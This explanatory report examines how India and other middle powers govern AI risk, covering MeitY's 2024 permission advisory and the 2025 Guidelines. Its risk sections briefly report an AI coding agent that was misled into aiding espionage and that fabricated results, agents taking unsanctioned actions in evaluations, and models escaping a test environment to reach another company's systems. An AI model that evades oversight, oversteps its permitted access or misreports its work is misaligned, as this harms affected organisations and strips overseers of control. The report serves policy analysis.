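# How India and other middle powers govern AI risk, from self-regulation to binding law

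## Middle powers, AI risk and the kinds of rules a state can make

AI governance covers the laws, codes of conduct and public bodies through which states and companies try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People in other countries use those models or are affected by others' use of them. India is the most populous of these countries. In March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told companies to get permission before releasing some AI models, but dropped the requirement within weeks. In November 2025 it published guidelines that relied mostly on voluntary measures, and in October 2026 the government said that India now needed an AI law. South Korea, Japan, Vietnam, Canada, Brazil, Australia and the United Kingdom have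 also had to choose between voluntary measures and binding law, and have made different choices.

### Which states are middle powers

In AI, a middle power is a state with substantial economic or diplomatic influence that does not lead in building frontier models. In practice, this means most large economies other than the United States and China. The European Union is also a separate case, because it legislates for 27 countries and has more influence over rule-making than any middle power has alone.

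Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what "middle power" means. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that definitions draw variously on military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and how a country's diplomats describe it. Writers on AI narrowed the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped that wealth test because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions surveyed. They instead test whether a state hosts a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but both companies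 fall below the threshold on estimated compute, so both countries count as middle powers.

Other labels carry other assumptions. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, uses the term "technological swing states", which suggests countries whose support both rivals have to seek. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, divide the world into "producer states" and "dependent states". This blunter split puts Japan in the same group as Malta and suggests that both have very little bargaining power.

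India fits none of these labels neatly. Rankings of power in Asia place it third, behind the United States and China, on the border between a middle and a major power. It has about 1.4 billion people, more internet users than any country except China, and a very large software workforce. Yet no developer headquartered in India had crossed the 10²⁶ line by the end of July 2026, although Indian companies such as Sarvam AI train smaller language models. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* calls the country a rising "digital middle power". This is about right, because India matters a great deal as a market and a source of engineers, but much less as a producer of frontier models.

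### The United States, the European Union and China in late 2026

In the United States, a presidential order of 2 June 2026 creates a voluntary framework for cooperation between the government and frontier developers. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, the order also prohibits any mandatory licence or pre-release clearance for models. Binding duties come from the states, above all from California's Senate Bill 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that the bill has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

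The European Union's AI Act is a general statute that regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It sets extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments in mid-2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

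China has no single national AI law, but the government plans to speed up work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Meanwhile, its agencies regulate individual topics through binding rules. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the internet regulator penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-made content.

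### Three kinds of risk

Much confusion in AI policy comes from using one word, risk, for problems that call for different kinds of authority.

Harms from everyday use are the most familiar. A hiring tool marks down women's applications, a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to get money from her father, or someone posts a fake video of a candidate the night before an election. The victim is in a particular place, and a court can usually reach an employer, bank or platform nearby. A state can punish the fraud or order the platform to take the video down without dealing with the company that trained the model. Schwab and colleagues illustrate the limits of this approach with sexual imagery of children, since whether a model can produce it depends on the model's training data and safety tuning, and the images can then appear wherever people use the model.

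Deliberate misuse of strong models is a different problem, because the model's own capability makes the harm possible or much easier to cause. The main fears are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that the US developer Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got Anthropic's coding agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work of spying on roughly thirty organisations. The campaign succeeded against a small number of them. The agent also made up results, so people had to check its work, which held the operators back in 2025 but may not be a lasting limit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over eighteen months the best public models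 went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. By July 2026 the strongest closed models were completing an attack on a different simulated network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, in six or seven out of ten attempts.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Schwab and colleagues include systems that resist or get around human oversight, and systems that repeatedly improve themselves. The evidence here is harder to interpret. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests models, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The same month OpenAI disclosed that models running with reduced safeguards had escaped what it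 believed was an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the description, common in the press, of these models as having "gone rogue", because the models had been told to find complex paths through a computer system and did so, and nobody had enforced a boundary. On that account the incident was a failure of containment rather than a loss of control as defined above. It is still a bad sign, because the same containment would have to hold against a model that disobeyed its instructions.

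Developers make the decisions that matter most for misuse and loss of control: what goes into the training data, which requests the model refuses, who tests it and under what conditions. India can imprison a person who uses a model to attack its power grid, but it has far less power to ensure before release that the model would refuse to help. Schwab and colleagues describe the common position of middle powers as governing models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

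Middle powers can also lose access to the foreign models they depend on. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A middle power could try to avoid this by building its own frontier model, but the cost of doing so multiplies by two to three and a half every year, according to estimates cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, and two countries control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, though it is more hopeful about several acting together.

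Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, change a middle power's position but do not improve it much. No foreign government can switch off a copy already running in Bengaluru, but no developer can withdraw a copy from a criminal either. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. It completed the twenty-hour simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

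Middle powers may be less helpless than all this suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves argue that a large share of near-term cyber risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain models, which any country can regulate, and that the attacks so far exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose scepticism Schwab and colleagues set out to test, goes further and thinks these governments should concentrate on deployment. That is sound advice for cyberattacks, but it is less reassuring for weapons or loss of control, where a rule about deployment may take effect only after the dangerous system exists.

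### From principles to treaties

A state can act on any of these risks with instruments that differ widely in legal force. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | A government, expert committee or international body | Usually nobody | Criticism |
| Industry code | Companies or their trade association | The companies, sometimes an outside auditor | Damage to reputation or loss of membership |
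| Ministry advisory | A ministry, on its own authority | The same ministry | Official pressure; lawyers dispute whether anything more can follow |
| Sector regulator's rule | A body such as a central bank, under its own statute | The regulator's inspectors | Fines, orders or loss of a licence, for supervised firms only |
| Delegated rule | A ministry, using a power that an Act gives it | The ministry or a regulator, and the courts | Whatever consequence the parent Act provides |
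| Statute | The legislature | Regulators, police and courts | Fines, damages, sometimes prison |
| Treaty | States, by negotiation | The member states, often through a committee | Diplomatic pressure on the state that broke it |

Self-regulation means rules that companies write or adopt for themselves, with no legal penalty for breaking them. For most companies, binding law starts with delegated rules, but banks must also treat their regulator's instructions as binding. These boundaries are not firm, because a voluntary code gains strength when a statute refers to it. For example, developers may rely on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but following the code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following an official European standard would.

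The treaty's place at the bottom of the table also needs qualifying, because a treaty binds states and normally affects an AI company only once a national law imposes the duty on it. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Eleven non-member countries helped negotiate it, none of them from South Asia. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in its text on loss of control over AI or on AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

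The survey gives a fair idea of which instruments middle powers use. It covered 101 legal and policy instruments in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and looked for provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions addressed how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The survey leaves out defence and voluntary industry commitments, and it measures what the texts require, so it cannot show whether companies comply with binding or non-binding rules. India had provisions in all four areas. It also had three definitions of general-purpose AI, none of them in a document with more force than a national strategy.

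### The Indian statutes that already apply

Four in five of the public bodies in that survey had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and India too has relied mainly on laws that Parliament passed for other purposes. India Briefing's compliance guide *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (November 2026) refers companies using AI to two of these laws, the IT Act and the DPDP Act.

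The older law is the Information Technology Act 2000. Parliament passed it to give electronic records and signatures legal standing and to punish computer crime. Later amendments added offences such as identity theft and cheating by impersonation, which police can also apply to deepfakes. The Act's most important provision for AI policy is section 79, the safe harbour, which protects an "intermediary" (a business that stores or transmits material for others) from liability for what its users post. If a user uploads a defamatory video, the person it defames can sue the user but ordinarily not the platform.

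The protection applies only if the platform does not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter its contents. The platform must not have conspired in or encouraged the unlawful act. It must also remove unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court took this to mean a court order or a government notification, so a private complaint is not enough. Finally, the platform must observe whatever "due diligence" the central government prescribes.

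MeitY sets those due diligence requirements in delegated rules, the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules 2021. The original rules gave platforms 36 hours to act on a court or government order, and 24 hours to act on a complaint about intimate images or impersonation, including "artificially morphed" pictures. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must also appoint a compliance officer who lives there and whom the courts can hold personally liable. A platform that breaks the rules loses the safe harbour, its defence against any lawsuit or prosecution over its users' posts, and few large companies would risk that.

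This gives MeitY an unusually convenient way to put pressure on companies. It can add conditions to the safe harbour by amending the 2021 rules, without a new Act, although Parliament may annul the change afterwards and the courts may find that it exceeds the parent statute. The Bombay High Court did so in September 2024, when it struck down an amendment that would have let a government unit identify false news about the government's own business. The threat of losing the safe harbour also works better on some companies than on others. A social network plainly carries other people's material, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so it is doubtful whether its developer counts as an intermediary with a safe harbour to lose.

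The second statute is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023. It requires organisations to have a person's consent, or another lawful ground listed in the Act, before they process that person's digital data, and to keep the data secure. A Data Protection Board can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India, which matters because most of the leading AI developers are foreign. But it exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, so it does not cover much of what developers collect from the open web for training. The government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave organisations eighteen months to prepare for most of the duties.

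Neither Act provides for official approval of an AI model before its release, and in March 2024 MeitY asked for exactly that.

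## India's March 2024 advisory requiring permission for AI models

In April 2023, about a year before the advisory, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the government was not considering an AI law or any regulation of AI's growth, according to Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*. About two months later, MeitY was planning to regulate AI through a new Digital India Act, a change that Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) calls a U-turn. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers and scholars for *India's Advance on AI Regulation*. They attribute such swings to disagreement inside the government between MeitY, which preferred light regulation, and other officials, who thought it was doing too little.

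While the Digital India Act remained a proposal, MeitY issued advisories, which at first covered material that people post rather than the release of AI models. It began with deepfakes in November 2023, when it asked the largest social media companies to take down a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected, as Amber Sinha recounts in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024). A further advisory, on 26 December, went to all intermediaries. According to MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, the ministry wanted platforms to remind users at every login which content the 2021 rules prohibit, and to find and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. The ministry warned that platforms' safe harbour depended on compliance.

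### The Gemini answer

In February 2024 a journalist posted screenshots on X of Google's chatbot, Gemini, answering whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. According to Scroll, Gemini answered that Modi had been accused of policies that some experts would call fascist, and mentioned his party's Hindu nationalism and crackdown on dissent. It gave no clear answer when asked the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

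The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on 23 February, less than twelve hours after the journalist tagged him, according to The Wire. NewsDrum's *Netizens allege bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* reports that he called Gemini's answers "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of the 2021 rules and of several provisions of the criminal code. This was a stretch, because Rule 3(1)(b) lists what a platform must tell its users not to post, and no user had written the answers. Whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary was still unsettled in July 2026, when the ministry told an MP that it depends on the service's nature and functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

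Google changed the model and pointed out that Gemini was experimental and not entirely reliable, according to *India advises pre approval for new AI deployments by tech firms*. That defence seems to have annoyed the minister further. His ministry had already made unreliability a reason to require permission when he wrote on 2 March, in a statement quoted in Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling*, that "nobody can escape accountability by apologising later."

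### The advisories of 1 and 15 March

MeitY's cyber law group sent the advisory to companies on 1 March 2024 without publishing it. Its central clause, in MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), required companies to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering users any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model, and to label the model as fallible. Chandrasekhar described the notice as "signalling that this is the future of regulation", according to TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches*.

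On 4 March he posted two clarifications on X. One limited the advisory to "significant platforms" and excluded start-ups. In the other, he argued that platforms already faced liability if an undertested model caused harm or enabled unlawful content. He said their best protection was labelling, user consent and, for major platforms, government permission.

The ministry replaced the advisory on the evening of 15 March, one day before companies' first reports were due. The table compares the 1 March text with the replacement as described by the law firm JSA in its note *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* and by the business site Inc42.

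| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Needed for any "under-testing" or "unreliable" model | Dropped |
| Labels on models | A warning that output may be wrong, perhaps in a consent pop-up | Kept; an equivalent to the pop-up will do |
| Synthetic content | A label or permanent metadata on anything usable as misinformation or a deepfake, to help trace its origin | Kept; metadata must also identify whoever later alters the content |
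| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share content that breaks the 2021 rules or the IT Act | Kept, and extended to content unlawful under any other law |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the integrity of elections | Kept |
| Terms of service | Must explain the consequences of sharing unlawful material | Kept |
| Action-taken report | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
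| Legal warning | Breaking the Act or the rules may lead to prosecution | Kept |
| Start date | Immediate | Immediate |

MeitY dropped the two duties that would have required companies to deal with it directly, and kept or widened all the requirements about content. The new wording also covered "further development" on an unreliable model, which would include companies that adapt a model someone else trained.

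Both texts addressed all intermediaries and platforms. The exemption for start-ups appeared only in the minister's posts, which had no statutory effect, as the lawyer Arya Tripathy points out in *Analysis* (2024).

### What a start-up and a large platform had to do

Suppose a start-up in Pune runs a chatbot that advises farmers on crop diseases, and a social network with 200 million Indian users is about to add an image generator.

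On Saturday 2 March the two companies had the same duties on paper. The start-up needed permission to keep offering its chatbot, which was arguably "unreliable" because it sometimes mistakes one blight for another. The social network needed permission to launch. Both had to warn users about errors, mark synthetic content that could mislead, and send MeitY a report by 16 March, according to Lexplosion's compliance note. Neither could have known how to apply for permission, because MeitY had not specified what information it wanted, what tests a model had to pass or how it would process applications. The social network's most careful option was to postpone the launch. The start-up had to guess what to do until Monday, when the minister's post appeared to exempt it from all these duties.

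On 16 March the social network could launch without permission, and it did not have to submit a report. It still had to warn users that output might be wrong, embed a permanent identifier in images that could deceive, ensure the metadata showed any later changes, and state the penalties for misuse in its terms of service.

It was less clear whether start-ups had to comply. Inc42 lists eight recipients of the advisory, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and the Indian network ShareChat, and says the Indian model developers Sarvam AI and Krutrim did not receive it. Yet JSA read the new text as applying to every intermediary and platform, and Tripathy advised all intermediaries to follow it until the ministry clarified. A start-up that took this advice had more to do on 16 March than on 5 March, when it could still rely on the minister's post. The warning label would have cost it almost nothing.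 Tripathy expected the metadata requirement to be slow and expensive to meet, and thought that even a developer outside the rules would probably take on these duties through its contracts with platforms.

### The dispute over legal force

Lawyers mainly objected that MeitY had no power to require permission. Sinha found no law cited in the advisory that would allow it, and noted that advisories can only explain existing law. Tripathy called the clause arguably an overreach because it was meant to create a licensing system that the IT Act does not provide for.

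Both ministers replied that the advisory was not binding and only encouraged voluntary compliance, according to JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which used "must", took effect immediately and ended with a warning about prosecution. Chandrasekhar's other argument, that permission would protect companies from liability they already faced, is even harder to defend. Sinha asked which provision lets the government offer extra protection to a platform that is supposedly breaking the law, and why start-ups should go without it. The ministers answered neither question in their clarifications.

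Tripathy explains that ignoring the 15 March advisory might not be an offence in itself, but the same conduct could breach the due diligence rules that the advisory elaborates, and a platform could then lose its safe harbour. This reasoning applies to the clauses on misinformation and unlawful content, which restate existing rules, but it would not have applied to the permission requirement, because no existing rule required permission.

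In March 2026 MeitY published a draft rule that would require intermediaries to follow its written advisories, guidelines and codes of practice to keep safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that platforms could previously contest or delay acting on an advisory without a defined legal penalty. The ministry called the change "clarificatory" but also said one purpose was to make its directions more enforceable, which comes close to admitting that the earlier advisories were not enforceable. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that the rule would give force to instruments with no basis in law, according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs*. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) warned that executive notices would replace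 court orders and formal notifications.

As its one real safeguard, the draft would require each direction to name its legal basis and be consistent with the Act. The 2024 permission clause would probably have failed that test. In August 2026 an official said MeitY might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Meanwhile, the ministry has kept issuing advisories, including one in October 2026 that urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026).

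### Vague terms, start-ups and the election

No Indian law defines "undertested" or "unreliable" AI, and Sinha thought this made meaningful compliance almost impossible. Tripathy adds that India had no testing standard, certificate or recognised laboratory to determine whether a model fit either term, and that even the most widely used tools make mistakes. The legal site IPRMENTLAW concluded that the label requirement seemed to cover every AI product on the market. MeitY kept both terms in its 15 March version, where their vagueness mattered less because a company unsure whether its model is unreliable can simply add the warning.

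Start-up founders and investors objected most loudly. Pratik Desai, whose company Kissan AI was training a low-cost model to recognise pests and crop diseases, called the advisory "terrible and demotivating". Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called it a travesty. They argued that a giant company can pay for testing and wait for official approval, while a small one may run out of money first. The exemption of 4 March addressed part of this complaint, but it did not make clear when a start-up would become "significant". It also did nothing for foreign companies like Perplexity, which are neither Indian start-ups nor social networks.

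The advisory's timing also raised concerns about election speech, since voting in India's general election was due to begin on 19 April. The Internet Governance Project linked the advisory to the Gemini row and the coming vote, and pointed to its clause on the integrity of the electoral process. IPRMENTLAW asked whether a chatbot that stated a fact about a political leader could violate that clause. The ministry never defined what the integrity of the electoral process meant. Chandrasekhar publicly defended the advisory by saying that every platform on the Indian internet has a duty to be "safe and trusted", but this does not address who decides what is safe to say about a candidate.

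### A licensing scheme or control of political content

MeitY had made no arrangements for anyone to examine AI models, which a licensing scheme would need, and it put the permission requirement in a notice about platforms' duties over content. Both facts count against the episode's reputation as India's failed attempt to license AI models, although the permission clause and the minister's remark about the future of regulation support that reading.

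The timing and the later revision support the political reading. The advisory came only a week after the minister attacked Gemini, and the ministry kept the clause on elections when it dropped the permission requirement. Other facts fit this reading less well. MeitY had been issuing advisories on deepfakes for months before anyone asked Gemini about Modi, and much of the March text continued that work. The ministry also dropped the permission requirement five weeks before the first votes, though it would have been the strongest tool for controlling chatbots' answers during the campaign. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the 1 March advisory resulted from the influence of another agency, which they do not name, rather than MeitY's own initiative. If so, the people who wanted the permission requirement may have had different aims from those who drafted the deepfake clauses.

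The evidence best supports a reading between these two. MeitY had been regulating content since November, and after an AI model gave an embarrassing answer about the prime minister, it hastily added a licensing clause that it had no way to administer. Political sensitivity explains that haste better than it explains the advisory as a whole.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, judges the reversal more kindly, as a sign of agility and a return to self-regulation, while conceding that "the hammer will be nearby". The ministry did correct a bad mistake in two weeks, faster than many governments would have. But "self-regulation" is too generous a term, since companies still had official instructions and a warning about prosecution.

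### Approval before release

The government acted after a model gave an answer that a minister considered biased, and its test was whether output might be wrong. Neither advisory addressed what a model can do in dangerous hands. Reliability is a poor guide to the risks of misuse and loss of control. By that measure, a chatbot that gives accurate help with a nerve agent is more reliable than one that confuses two crop diseases. A rule based on reliability covers nearly every model, including harmless ones, and gives officials no reason to scrutinize most closely the few that pose these risks.

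For this reason the episode is weak evidence against approval before release in general. It shows that a ministry cannot create such a system by letter, without a statute, a definition of which models it covers or anyone to test them. It does not show whether official testing would find dangerous capabilities, or what a narrow scheme would cost, because MeitY set no tests and withdrew the requirement after two weeks. None of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed wanted a standalone AI law, but Microsoft had advocated new laws aimed at "highly capable AI foundation models", so the industry did not reject every rule for advanced models.

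The more serious risk of requiring approval is that a government that can hold back a model for safety reasons can also hold it back because of what it says about the prime minister. India's first attempt to require approval mixed the two motives. A statute could reduce this risk, though not remove it, by limiting approval to named capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and giving the testing to a body outside the ministry.

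The Gemini row also showed that India already had influence over a foreign developer. Google changed its chatbot after a minister complained on social media, before MeitY had told any company to seek permission. Changing one answer costs little for a company with a large Indian market to protect. Delaying or retraining a frontier model would cost far more, and MeitY withdrew its demand before any company had to decide whether to do so.

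## India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025

MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. They advise Indian regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". Twenty months earlier, MeitY had told companies to get permission for unreliable AI models. The Guidelines are a policy document with no legal force of their own. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reports that S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation.

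### The January 2025 draft and what changed

Work on the Guidelines began before the March 2024 advisory. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under its principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, and that November a subcommittee on AI governance started work. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft on 6 January 2025, according to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, and received more than 2,500 submissions on it. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a committee to review the submissions and write the final text. Its chairman was Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, who had also sat on the subcommittee.

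The annex to the Guidelines names eleven people on this committee. Six worked for or advised MeitY, its IndiaAI programme or the telecoms department, and two were fellows of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The other three were a law firm partner, the co-founder of the software industry think tank iSPIRT, and Ravindran. None of the eleven came from a consumer or civil liberties group.

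The main change was in the purpose of regulation. The subcommittee had written that regulation should aim to "minimise the risk of harm" (Storyboard18, *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025). Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, thought this brought India closer to the EU's AI Act than to Britain's lighter approach. The final text lists "Innovation over Restraint" among its principles. The subcommittee had also discussed licensing AI companies, although it preferred to start by regulating activities; Ravindran's committee discouraged licensing. The subcommittee wanted AI provisions in the proposed Digital India Act, while Ravindran's committee recommended amending existing Acts.

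The committee kept much of the draft, including a coordinating body, an incident database, voluntary industry commitments and the techno-legal approach. Sridhar had criticised the draft for neglecting the use of personal data to train models, which the final text discusses at some length.

Some published comments on the draft had asked for a change of emphasis. Rautray (2025), in *AI Governance Guidelines*, warned that a harm-based approach could stifle innovation, and the Internet Governance Project (2025), in *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, urged India to put domestic innovation and competitiveness first. The committee did not say which submissions had persuaded it.

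### Seven principles and six areas

The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report by a committee of India's central bank. They are Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. The recommendations cover six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions.

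Most of the principles would fit any country's AI strategy. "Innovation over Restraint" is more distinctive, but it is narrower than its title suggests. The committee prefers responsible innovation to caution "all other things being equal", which makes the principle a tie-breaker. An official choosing between two equally safe policies should take the one that allows more innovation, but the principle does not require accepting more danger in return for innovation.

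### Existing laws first

The committee's central finding is that a separate AI law is "not needed given the current assessment of risks". It qualified this with "at this stage" and called for an urgent review of existing laws to find gaps.

India's general approach is to have sector regulators govern the uses of AI and, in the committee's words, "not to regulate the underlying technology itself." If a bank and a hospital used the same language model, the central bank would supervise the bank's lending and health authorities would supervise the hospital's diagnoses, but neither would be responsible for the model.

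Besides the impersonation offences that cover deepfakes, the committee cited consumer law, under which the authorities can penalise a company for misleading claims about an AI product. It also gave an example of a possible gap in the law. India bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus, because some families use them to abort girls, but an AI model that analyses radiology images could provide the same information. The committee wanted the government to review the ban with such models in mind.

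### Voluntary measures and when they may become binding

The committee relied first on industry codes, technical standards and self-certification for risks that existing laws do not cover well. It suggested rewarding companies that adopt these measures with government endorsements, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some legal immunity. Published transparency reports, scrutiny by competitors and parliamentary hearings would put pressure on companies that do not adopt them.

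The committee wrote that, as the industry matures, some voluntary measures "may be converted into mandatory baseline requirements", which regulators would enforce. It set no date for this and gave no criteria for judging when the industry was mature. It suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months, a period that ended in November 2026. By then, the IT minister was saying that AI's risks warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

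The guidelines are also inconsistent about what is voluntary. One list of recommendations would "mandate" complaints procedures and "impose" obligations on developers and deployers, while the practical guidance for industry treats complaints procedures as guidance for companies. A company could reasonably read this as advance notice of a rule, but it could not tell who would make the rule or when.

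Critics of the voluntary approach expected companies to do as little as possible, a point Sridhar made about the draft. The Internet Freedom Foundation, writing in The Wire about the final text, called for binding duties on high-risk AI systems. Even the Internet Governance Project, which favours industry responsibility, wrote that the success of voluntary measures depends on the industry's intention and ability to comply. It suggested that AI for medical diagnosis might need the same kind of review as prescription drugs. The committee accepted part of this argument, saying that high-risk uses in health or finance may need additional safeguards.

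The techno-legal approach is meant to make compliance depend less on goodwill. The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, an Indian system first used in finance. A person permits a specific use of their data, the system records that permission in a digital token, and the data moves only with the token. A version for AI training would apply the same check before personal data reached a developer. The committee acknowledged that the privacy technology can reduce a model's performance and does little to govern what the model does after training. The second limitation matters more for safety, because a model trained only on authorised data could still help someone attack a power station.

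### Graded liability

The committee favoured "graded" liability, under which responsibility depends on what a company did, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. Suppose a hospital uses a foreign developer's model to read chest scans and the model misses a tumour. If the developer had warned that it had never tested the model on Indian patients, and the hospital used it without a radiologist, most of the responsibility would fall on the hospital. If the developer had hidden poor test results, more would fall on the developer.

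This principle is sensible but far from a usable rule. The committee did not say how much weight each factor should carry or who must prove what, and in the hospital example the developer would hold much of the evidence. The committee wanted Parliament to amend the IT Act to distinguish developers, deployers and users. It also shared the doubt about whether the safe harbour covers chatbots, and thought the safe harbour would probably not protect many AI systems that generate or modify content.

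### An incident database

The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to show which harms occur in India, how often and why. Sector regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and the national system would query them. Companies could report confidentially and without fear of penalties. Officials would use the reports to design a risk classification suited to India.

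The guidelines define an incident in two ways. The main text uses the OECD's definition, which requires an event that leads to harm. The glossary also includes an event in which a system behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing harm". If an AI agent tried to disconnect part of a power grid and an engineer stopped it in time, that would be an incident under the glossary's definition but might not be under the OECD's. The broader definition is better for a database meant to give early warning.

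Rautray objected that the subcommittee had not explained why India needed separate reporting of AI incidents when it already had rules on data breaches and cyber incidents. One answer is that AI can cause harm without any breach of security, as when a hiring tool rejects women for years. However, reporting to the proposed AI database would be voluntary, whereas India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours.

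### Loss of control and human oversight

The Guidelines list six categories of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, threats to national security, and loss of control, which they say "could disrupt public order and safety". The list mentions cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but not AI help with making biological or chemical weapons.

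The committee said the risk arises because AI systems "can evolve in ways that are difficult to fully predict". It recommended human checks "where appropriate" at critical decision points, so that a person can review or override a system's output before it causes harm. It suggested circuit breakers, automated checks and built-in limits for systems that act too quickly for a person to supervise, such as those used in high-speed trading. It also wanted regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting procedures in critical sectors. Its formal recommendation is to "require" human oversight and other safeguards, "especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure".

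Under "People First", the committee wrote that humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible". In discussing future risks, it also warned that advanced systems might create "covert protocols" or work together in ways that cause a disruptive loss of control.

This is more than many governments had published about loss of control by late 2025, and the point about trading systems shows that the committee understood a limit of human oversight. But nearly all the safeguards apply to how organisations use AI systems. The committee did not propose that developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, or prove that they can shut a model down. Its glossary defines a "human in the loop" as a way to improve a system's performance and reliability, and does not mention stopping the system. A bank or power company that followed all this advice would be safer, but it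 would still have to trust the developer's account of how the model behaves when unmonitored.

### The AI Governance Group and its expert committee

The committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group, chaired by the principal scientific adviser, to coordinate policy. Its suggested members included the home and foreign ministries and the regulators for telecoms, competition, data protection, banking and securities.

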